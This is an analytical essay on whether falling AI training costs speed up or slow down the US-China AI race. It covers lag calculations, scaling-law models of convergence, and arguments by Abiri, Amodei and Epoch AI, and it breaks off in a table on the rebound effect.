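# Do Efficiency Gains in AI Speed Up or Slow Down the Race Between States?

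## What an efficiency gain is, and how a lead is measured

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and every year they need fewer operations and less money to reach a given level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. Analysts disagree about how such savings affect the rivalry between states, because both sides can use them. A country that is behind can afford to copy what the leader did last year, while the leader can put the same saving into a stronger model.

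The race is chiefly between the United States and China, though companies train the models. Three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models on the market. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts them with a "rotating cast of dozens" of Chinese developers, of which DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are among the best known. The frontier is the highest level of ability that any developer has reached at a given date. Every model on it since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Washington tries to preserve this lead with export controls, which forbid firms to sell the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to Chinese buyers without a government licence. Both governments are still racing, though ABC News' *As the world debates the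 risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both say they worry about the technology's risks.

### Compute, efficiency and price

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 was a much better model and took about a fifth of the operations to train.

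How much AI ability a developer gets per dollar depends on hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. For AI chips, it doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021, according to figures cited by Pilz and colleagues. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, through better methods and better data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which reported one of the early measurements, found that by 2019 developers needed 97.7% less compute to match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This was a gain of about 44-fold. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since much of the gain in language models may come from cleaner and better-chosen training data, as Epoch AI's *The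 least understood driver of AI progress* argues.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ in 2024 terms, because a developer using 2024 methods would need that many operations to get the same result. Almost all of the rest of this section depends on this measure, which has two weaknesses. Its value depends on which performance test the analyst picks, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out. Using it also assumes that a gain is worth the same factor to everyone, which is false for scale-dependent innovations, methods whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of compute used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines such methods formally.

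Effective compute has another weakness that matters directly for races. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the measure but acknowledges that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for abilities already achieved than at pushing the frontier outward. Catch-up progress usually means the rate at which the compute needed to match an achieved ability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures it by drawing a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute yet. Fast catch-up progress does not necessarily mean that the leader's next model will improve at the same rate.

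A follower can also gain ability without discovering or even understanding the leader's methods. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire describes how a company sends hundreds of thousands or millions of queries to another company's model and trains its own on the answers. American labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over Chinese firms distilling American models in violation of the terms of service. According to McGuire, distillation replaces only part of the training process.

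The other way is to download a model that someone else has trained. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and lets customers send queries. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the parameters are released, the developer cannot withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Running a large open-weight model still takes powerful hardware, so a follower who downloads one avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it.

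### One curve, two effects

The simplest account of what cheaper training does to leaders and followers is the model that Pilz and colleagues built, adapting earlier work by Tucker and others on data efficiency. A developer invests *i* dollars. The hardware of the day converts the money into a compute budget, $b = f_h(i)$, and the methods of the day convert the budget into performance, $p = f_a(b)$. Put together:

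$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ is hardware price-performance and $f_a$ is algorithmic efficiency. Both improve with time, so the same investment yields a higher *p* next year than this year. Performance in this model means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. Capability means what an AI system can do in the world. The two are kept separate because performance improves smoothly, while a capability such as writing working code may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some level.

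On a graph of performance against investment, the curve slopes upward, and an efficiency gain shifts the whole curve. A given level of performance then requires less investment, so more actors can reach it. This is the access effect. The shift also raises the performance achieved at any given investment, for large spenders as well as small ones, which is the performance effect. The two effects are the horizontal and vertical measures of the same shift, so it makes little sense to ask which is stronger. Neither can occur without the other as long as performance has room to rise.

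The paper illustrates this with three actors waiting for some "Capability X": a large compute investor, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual or research collective. It gives no dollar figures, so this example uses round numbers for illustration. The three budgets are $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million, respectively. Capability X costs $10 billion at the start, and the cost falls tenfold with each time step.

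At the start, nobody can afford Capability X. After one step it costs 1 billion, and only the large investor gets it. The secondary actor gets it after two steps, and the collective after three, when it costs 10 million. The large investor has then lost its monopoly on Capability X, but it is spending a hundred times what X now costs, on a model that can presumably do things the other two cannot. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account of the same work by Heim and Pilz, illustrates a case where the large investor has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the secondary actor reaches X.

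The example assumes, for simplicity, that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to the improvements, and that everyone uses only models they trained themselves. The paper later relaxes these assumptions, and none of them holds in the contest between the United States and China. The leaders have raised their spending fast and keep their best methods secret, which lengthens their lead. Followers shorten that lead by distilling and downloading models that others trained.

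The model also determines the order in which actors reach a capability, but it gives little information about the interval between them. Heim and Pilz call that interval the critical period and expect it to be short. A government that wants to know how soon a rival could match it mainly needs to know how long the interval is.

### Three measures of a lead

People who talk about the American lead may have any of three quantities in mind, and these can move separately.

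The compute ratio compares how much computing power each side has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The ratio can be larger between individual companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It calls developers with frontier-scale compute "compute-rich" and those with about a tenth of it "compute-poor".

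These ratios depend on what the analyst counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which estimates who owns the world's chips, leaves out chips smuggled into China. It cites an estimate of more than 100,000 such chips in 2024, but says smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions needed to close much of the gap. A count by country also misses chips that Chinese companies use abroad. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, McGuire recounts that the White House has said Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand.

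The ability gap compares what the two sides' best models can do at the same moment. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and scored it at 800 points on a combined scale, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about twelve times the odds. In the same month, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index.

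Much of the difference between these results may come from the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, the two models score 96% and 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which the best models score close to the maximum. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language, they score 78% and 44%. An average over tests like GPQA-Diamond will make the models look roughly equal whether or not they are. Ability also has no natural unit, so even a well-made scale doesn't show how much 460 points matter.

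The lag is the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has now. CAISI put the lag of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at eight months because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about that much earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and some of them are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train towards them. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

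Lags are measured in months, a unit everyone understands. They are also useful in practice, since AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open-weight equal as time for those who defend computer networks to prepare. On AISI's tests of hacking ability, that period was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these figures compare release dates, so they understate the lead of a company that holds back a strong model for internal use.

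### How the lag can shrink while the compute ratio stays fixed

A short calculation connects the measures. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, from more chips and better methods together, so that after *t* years it is $E_0 g^t$. Suppose the follower has *k* times less and grows at the same rate. At time *t* the follower has $E_0 g^t / k$. The lag *L*, in years, is how far back one must go to find the leader at that level:

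$$\frac{E_0\, g^{t}}{k} = E_0\, g^{\,t-L}$$

Cancel the common terms and $g^L = k$ remains, which gives

$$L = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

In this example, the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, so *k* = 10. The growth rates in the table are round numbers for illustration.

| Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year (*g*) | Lag at *k* = 10 |
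|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | none | 4× | 20 months |
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 11 months |
| 4× | 10× | 40× | 7.5 months |

The follower has a tenth of the leader's compute in every row, yet the lag falls from 20 months to seven and a half. The gap in ability can also stay the same. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points to a model's score, the score gap between the two sides is about the same in all three rows. Similarly, if two cars ten kilometres apart both accelerate to the same higher speed, they stay ten kilometres apart, but the second passes each milestone sooner after the first.

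A report that China has moved from eleven months behind to seven and a half could be true even if China has gained no ground in compute or relative ability. It could also reflect real gains. At *g* = 12, a follower that narrowed a tenfold gap to slightly less than fivefold would cut its lag by the same amount.

The calculation assumes that the leader and the follower have the same efficiency gains, so *k* has to include any difference in those gains. If the leader has secret methods worth a factor of three, the effective gap is thirtyfold and the lag at *g* = 12 rises to about 16 months. If distillation saves the follower a factor of three that the leader cannot match, the effective gap is 3.3 and the lag drops below six months. A saving of about that size is plausible. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times", on evidence it calls patchy.

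One can also use the formula to work backwards from an observed lag to its possible causes. With a full tenfold gap in effective compute, the average Chinese lag of seven months would require effective compute to grow about 50-fold a year. With 12-fold growth, the same lag would require a gap of only about fourfold. In the first case, both sides are moving fast and the follower is as far behind in compute as ever. In the second, the follower has found some way around its shortage of chips. Because both cases produce the same lag, distinguishing them requires independent evidence on how fast efficiency improves and who gets the improvements.

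### Three senses of "speed up"

Whether efficiency gains speed up the race is therefore at least three questions.

One question is whether the frontier advances sooner, and in the illustration it does. A leader whose effective compute grows 12-fold a year needs about 2.8 years to multiply it a thousandfold, while one at 40-fold a year needs about 1.9. This assumes that the growth in chips continues regardless of efficiency. If each chip does more, companies might buy fewer of them, or they might buy more because each is more valuable. Economists call the second response a rebound effect, meaning that people use more of a resource after they start using it more efficiently.

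Another question is whether the lag shrinks. Under the formula, it shrinks whenever *g* rises and *k* stays the same. But secret methods, scale-dependent innovations and faster spending by the leader all raise *k*, and in principle this can outweigh the rise in *g*.

There is no formula for whether the competitors feel more pressure to hurry. That depends on what people in companies and governments believe about the lag and what they fear would follow from losing the lead. The reception of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much belief and measurement can differ. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American executives and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and the release "jolted Silicon Valley". Two weeks later McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British assessment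 put K3 about six months behind in hacking ability, and that China was holding at six to eight months overall, both within the earlier range. By late November the mood had changed again, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

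## The view that cheaper training erodes leads

People who think cheaper training erodes leads start with the access effect, which is that the cost of any fixed level of performance keeps falling, so more developers can afford it. A leader that keeps improving could still stay ahead. But proponents add that returns to compute diminish, so each further multiplication of spending buys a smaller improvement than the last. On this view, a country that spends ten times as much as its rival gets only a slightly better model, and in time the difference hardly matters.

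Returns to compute do diminish on many tests. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and finds that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million now and will cost $1–10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut this spending sharply if it doesn't bring in revenue.

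The top of the field has also become more crowded. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied LM Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers, and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. They found more developers competing near the top and customers spreading their use more widely. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, as expected with diminishing returns.

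### Meek models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. It measures performance by loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The relation between loss and compute comes from a published curve known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

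$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

Here *C* is effective training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the other term by 10⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵, or 0.70, reducing it by 30%.

Two developers each spend $1,000 on their first model, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the paper's prices. The "meek" developer spends the same amount on every later model, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. This multiplier is the fivefold yearly growth in the compute of large training runs between 2010 and 2022, divided by the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware price-performance. Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Both developers benefit from better hardware and better algorithms, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9-fold a year and the leader's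 grows 14-fold.

Write $g_h$, $g_a$ and $g_i$ for the growth factors of hardware, algorithms and investment, and $\alpha$ for the exponent 0.155. The gap in loss after *t* years is

$$\Delta L(t) = 1070\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left[(g_h g_a)^{-\alpha t} - (g_h g_a g_i)^{-\alpha t}\right]$$

The gap starts at zero, widens while the leader pulls away, and narrows once the leader reaches the flat part of the curve. It peaks when the two losses are falling equally fast. Setting the derivative to zero gives the date:

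$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_h g_a g_i)}{\ln(g_h g_a)}\right)$$

With the paper's values, this is about 3.3 years. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, it is about 2.0 years.

Faster shared progress brings the peak forward because the leader's extra spending becomes a smaller part of its growth. With 2.8-fold shared progress, the leader's loss at first falls 1.93 times as fast as the meek developer's. This advantage then shrinks because the leader uses up the reducible loss sooner. How fast it shrinks depends only on $\alpha$ and the growth of investment. With tenfold progress, the leader's loss at first falls only 1.48 times as fast, so the two speeds become equal sooner. The peak is also lower, as these values from the formula show.

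| Years since equal budgets | Leader's spending per model | Gap in loss, algorithms 2.8× a year | Gap in loss, algorithms 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | $12,700 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its loss is less than a tenth of a point lower. This is the view's best argument. The leader's spending still improves its model, but after the peak its advantage shrinks every year.

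The timing of the peak is much less certain than the shape of the curve. The paper counts years from when the meek budget was the largest anyone spent, which for $1,000 was 2017. For the budget of GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019 that cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000, it estimates a peak in the early to mid 2020s. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes later, at nine or ten years. The floor on loss is also uncertain. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the difficulties that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes in using loss to set limits on AI development.

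### From a meek developer to a country

China differs from the meek developer because Chinese budgets are growing too. Suppose both countries' effective compute grows 14-fold a year and China has a seventh as much as America, roughly the ratio in Epoch AI's count of chips. On the same curve, the reducible part of China's loss is always 7⁰·¹⁵⁵, or 1.35, times America's. America's reducible loss shrinks by about a third each year, so the gap between the two countries also shrinks by about a third each year, from the start.

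The lag, however, stays constant at ln 7 / ln 14 years, or about nine months, by the formula in the previous section. The meek developer's lag has reached 4.8 years by year ten and is still growing, although the gap in loss has more than halved since its peak.

A follower's loss can therefore converge with the leader's without the follower ever catching up. The claim that leads erode also depends on the assumption that the last nine months of progress, or the last five years, are worth little. Most of the serious objections are to that assumption.

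### Running a model instead of training one

Most people who use AI never train a model, and Gundlach and colleagues predict much faster convergence for them. They imagine a user who can pay one cent per million tokens. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, and they infer from the slowest of several estimates of falling prices that this user can afford a model nine times larger each year. Under the Chinchilla law, training compute rises with the square of model size, so the training compute behind the user's model grows 81-fold a year, while the leader's effective compute grows only 14-fold. The user soon reaches the best model in existence, closing the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the 81-fold figure is somewhat too high because it counts some algorithmic gains twice.

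This result matters less to governments than to customers. It assumes that someone sells or releases the best model, but a state that relies on a rival's model may lose access to the next one. An open-weight release gives lasting access only to the model released.

The paper's data fit the inference model better than the training model. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came very close to the best models at any price. The paper had no compute figures for training, so it used parameter counts as a rough substitute, and developers publish those only for open models. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that the gap looks constant or may be growing. For models with seven billion parameters, a growing gap would fit the theory, which predicts a peak around 2027. But the largest gap they observed came in 2023 and 2024, which the training model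 did not predict.

### Abiri on national leads

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, applies the same idea to policy in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The article criticises what it calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a state should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. Putting them off only makes sense if moving faster for a while produces a lasting lead. People who expect the lead to last point to the cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and the difficulty customers would have switching from one company's AI to another's.

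Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index against them. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. America had about ten times China's AI computing capacity at the time and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

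Abiri attributes the erosion of leads mainly to efficiency. The price of running a model of a given standard fell 280-fold in two years, and DeepSeek trained a competitive model cheaply. Knowledge also spreads through open releases and through researchers who change jobs. A state that drops its safety rules to gain a few months therefore accepts "permanent risks for temporary benefits". Abiri grants that doing so could be rational if one year of superiority were decisive, for instance by letting a country secure its critical infrastructure first.

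The figures for MMLU and MATH are weak evidence, because by the end of 2024 the best models were approaching the maximum score on both tests, as they later did on GPQA-Diamond. The Arena figure is better evidence, because a ranking by votes has no maximum score, though voters may struggle to tell two very good answers apart.

A larger problem is that the United States still led more than a year after Abiri's figures end. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that China was eight months behind, and Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months. Each American advantage was temporary, but another replaced it. Abiri's argument therefore doesn't show that the lead itself is short-lived. Abiri is right that a rival will soon match any particular model, and this counts against dropping safety rules to release one sooner.

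### How much ability a small gap in loss can hide

OpenAI published its own loss figures in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in loss is key to understanding the advance of AI, which supports using loss as a measure. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not on the same scale as the Chinchilla curve. Still, GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 differ by only about 0.15 on OpenAI's scale, which suggests that small gaps in loss can matter.

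Small gaps can matter because errors accumulate. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by the same MIT group, give a simple formula. If an answer needs *T* tokens, all of them correct, and *L* is the reducible part of the loss, the chance of a correct answer is about

$$\text{Accuracy} = e^{-LT}$$

In year ten of the meek-models example, *L* is about 0.10 for the meek developer and 0.014 for the leader. Their models succeed 36% and 87% of the time on a ten-token answer, and 0.6% and 49% of the time on a 50-token answer. Real gaps are probably smaller, because the formula treats tokens as independent and assumes a model can't notice and repair a mistake. But a gap in loss that is minor on a short task can clearly be decisive on a long one.

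Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they modelled performance on a multi-step task as a benchmark score raised to the power of the number of steps. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps. Its peak also gets smaller in their figures, but they attribute this to their data, in which no model scored above 80%. That limits every model to at most 0.8⁵, or 33%, on a five-step task.

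The paper also calculates how many tokens of human text an ideal observer would need to decide which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which comes to 13 tokens when the gap peaks and 30 in year ten. The paper cites this increase as a sign of convergence, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so an ideal observer could still easily tell the models apart.

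The follow-up paper shows that the original conclusion depends on which metric is used. It calls a metric "meek" if the gap between a leader with exponentially growing investment and a developer without it tends to zero, and "mighty" if it does not. Any metric with a ceiling is meek, as long as more compute never lowers the score. Under mild conditions, a metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

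Both kinds of metric can often measure the same ability. Success rates on one-hour programming tasks are meek, because they cannot exceed 100%. The length of task that a model can complete half the time is mighty, because it is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step and can grow without limit. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so the best model will eventually be of little extra use. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will always want the best model.

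For states, the erosion view is strongest when a fixed level of ability is enough. A model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon is dangerous whether or not a better model exists. In such cases, according to the follow-up paper, restricting a rival's compute only delays the rival, as long as its hardware and methods keep improving exponentially. When more ability is always worth having, the same restriction can preserve a gap indefinitely.

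### Training beyond human text

The loss curve describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such models converge because only so many abilities help in predicting what people write, and larger models acquire increasingly rare ones. They are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded. A model trained this way can learn things that no human has written down.

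Since 2024 much of the progress has come from training that developers apply after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores are 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 happened after pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best capability score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning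 models arrived.

This undermines loss as a measure of the gap, but it doesn't show that leaders keep the gains. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Developers outside the closed American companies have evidently also found ways to improve models after pretraining. If these methods spread as fast as the older ones did, cheaper training would still erode leads, but along a different curve, and nobody yet knows that curve's shape or whether it has a floor.

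Pretraining has also stopped following the model, which predicts that with steady growth in effective compute, the leader's yearly improvement in loss will shrink by about a third each year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

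The acceleration may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data. If the acceleration is real, returns to each extra unit of compute may still be diminishing while OpenAI's effective compute grows much faster than before. That would be enough to undermine the forecast, which assumes steady growth as well as diminishing returns. Extra growth from methods that OpenAI can keep secret would weaken the erosion view more, because the model assumes that both sides get every improvement in method.

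### Contests that reward a small edge

Sometimes all that matters is which side is better. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the highest-scoring model. The leader may win it every time, even if the scores converge, because it is still slightly ahead. Gundlach and colleagues concede the point for adversarial settings, which they compare to running races, where a small difference in speed decides who wins.

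In board games such as Hex and Connect Four, researchers have found that playing strength rises as a power of training compute, with strength defined so that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. So a player with seven times its opponent's compute has the same odds of winning however good both become. If the player's budget grows every year while its opponent's stays fixed, its odds improve every year. The advantage disappears only when both sides approach perfect play, or when the game allows enough draws.

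Chess illustrates both sides of the argument. A cheap smartphone can now defeat the world champion, so a larger computer is unnecessary for beating humans but still useful against the strongest chess engine. Much of what states want from AI resembles a match between engines. For example, an intelligence agency that attacks a foreign network may face defenders who also use AI. The comparison is imperfect because finding weaknesses and repairing them are different skills, and general progress in AI may help one more than the other.

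### Evidence that would settle it

Fogelson and colleagues warn that the gap between America and China could grow on one metric while shrinking on a similar one. A fair test of whether cheaper training erodes leads therefore requires choosing the metric in advance, and it should be one without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete. A narrowing gap on a benchmark that stops at 100% isn't evidence of a shrinking lead, because the gap would narrow even if the leader's real advantage were growing.

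On such a metric, the view predicts that developers with fixed training budgets will first fall further behind the leader and then narrow the gap, even as the leader keeps multiplying its spending. For models with seven billion parameters, the narrowing is predicted to start around 2027. If their gap in task length were still widening several years later, the view would be wrong about the abilities that task length measures, even if the losses had converged as predicted.

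Prices would also help test this view. If the last few months of progress are worth little, customers should become unwilling to pay much extra for the newest model, so a lasting premium would count against the view. Without that premium, leaders would struggle to finance further exponential growth, and the gap in compute might itself begin to close.

Neither result would settle what happens in a direct contest between states. To test that, researchers could pit the best Chinese and American models against each other in simulated network attacks, with each side attacking and defending in turn, and repeat the exercise every year. If the results became more even while the compute ratio stayed at seven to one, leads would be eroding where states care about them most, whereas a steady American win rate would mean they were not.

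## The view that savings go into larger runs and keep leaders ahead

A developer that can train last year's model for a quarter of the price can save the difference or spend at least as much as before on a better model. People who think efficiency gains keep leaders ahead expect leading developers to choose the better model almost every time, because it is worth far more to them than the savings.

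Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that companies would spend every saving on smarter models. Shares in the chip designer Nvidia had fallen about 17% after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, apparently because investors briefly thought that a developer that needs fewer operations might buy fewer chips. Amodei called the fall baffling.

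### What reinvestment does to a lead

In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million training run might produce a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million run 40%, and a $100 million run 60%. Better methods and hardware lower the cost of a given result, and an improvement that halves that cost is a "compute multiplier" of two. According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and very occasionally finds one of about 10. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling by a factor of about four each year.

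Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a model that solves 60% of a set of tasks. A year later, it could train an equally good model for $25 million, or it could spend $100 million again, which now goes as far as $400 million did, and train a model that solves 72%. Amodei claims that companies choose the better model and usually raise the budget as well.

But reinvestment alone doesn't widen the gap. A follower with $10 million gains the same 12 points, going from 40% to 52%, and stays 20 points behind. The gap widens only if the leader raises its spending faster than the follower does. With a $1 billion budget, the leader would reach 92%, and the gap would double to 40 points.

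The argument therefore also requires that the follower be unable to match the leader's spending, and Amodei thought chips were China's constraint. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have those chips and thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting them too. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

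The essay also makes a prediction that we can now check. DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by adding a stage of reinforcement learning to an existing model. In early 2025 every company was spending little on this stage, and raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Amodei concluded that several companies could produce good reasoning models for the time being, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions and then billions.

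American companies have kept their lead, but their extra spending has not clearly lengthened it. Amodei had put DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, level with American models that were seven to ten months older. Eighteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about six months behind American models in hacking ability.

### The rebound effect

In early 2025, Epoch AI used economics to reach a similar conclusion about spending. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had responded to worries about DeepSeek by citing the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. The paradox is an extreme case of the rebound effect, in which people use so much more of a resource that the whole saving disappears.

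Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use, because the rebound is too small to cancel the saving. Results vary in other markets, where more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption but better fuel economy in vehicles has mostly cut drivers' costs.

This difference is probably due to what limits use in each case. A farmer in a dry region may have more land than they have water to irrigate. If better irrigation halves the water each field needs, the farmer can irrigate a second field or switch to a more profitable crop that needs more water. A driver whose new car burns half as much fuel still has the same commute, and driving twice as far would take twice as long, so fuel was not the main limit on how far they drove.

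A frontier developer has more ideas to test and more capability to gain than its compute allows, so it has reason to put efficiency savings into more experiments and larger training runs. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails has less use for the savings, because they have only so many emails.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. Write $S$ for spending, $p$ for price and $\sigma$ for the elasticity. In the standard model with constant elasticity,

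$$\frac{S_{\text{AI}}}{S_{\text{other}}} \propto \left(\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{other}}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

When the price of AI falls, AI's share of the budget rises if $\sigma$ is above one (AI is a gross substitute for other goods) and falls if $\sigma$ is below one (AI is a gross complement).

For example, a firm spends $1 million of its $100 million budget on AI. New methods then cut the number of operations each AI task needs by three quarters, while the price of an operation stays the same. The table shows the result for three values of the elasticity.

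| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | Spending on AI afterwards | AI tasks performed | Operations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.5 million | 2× | 0.5× |
| 1 | $1 million | 4× | 1× |
| 2 | $3.9 million | 15.5× | 3.9× |

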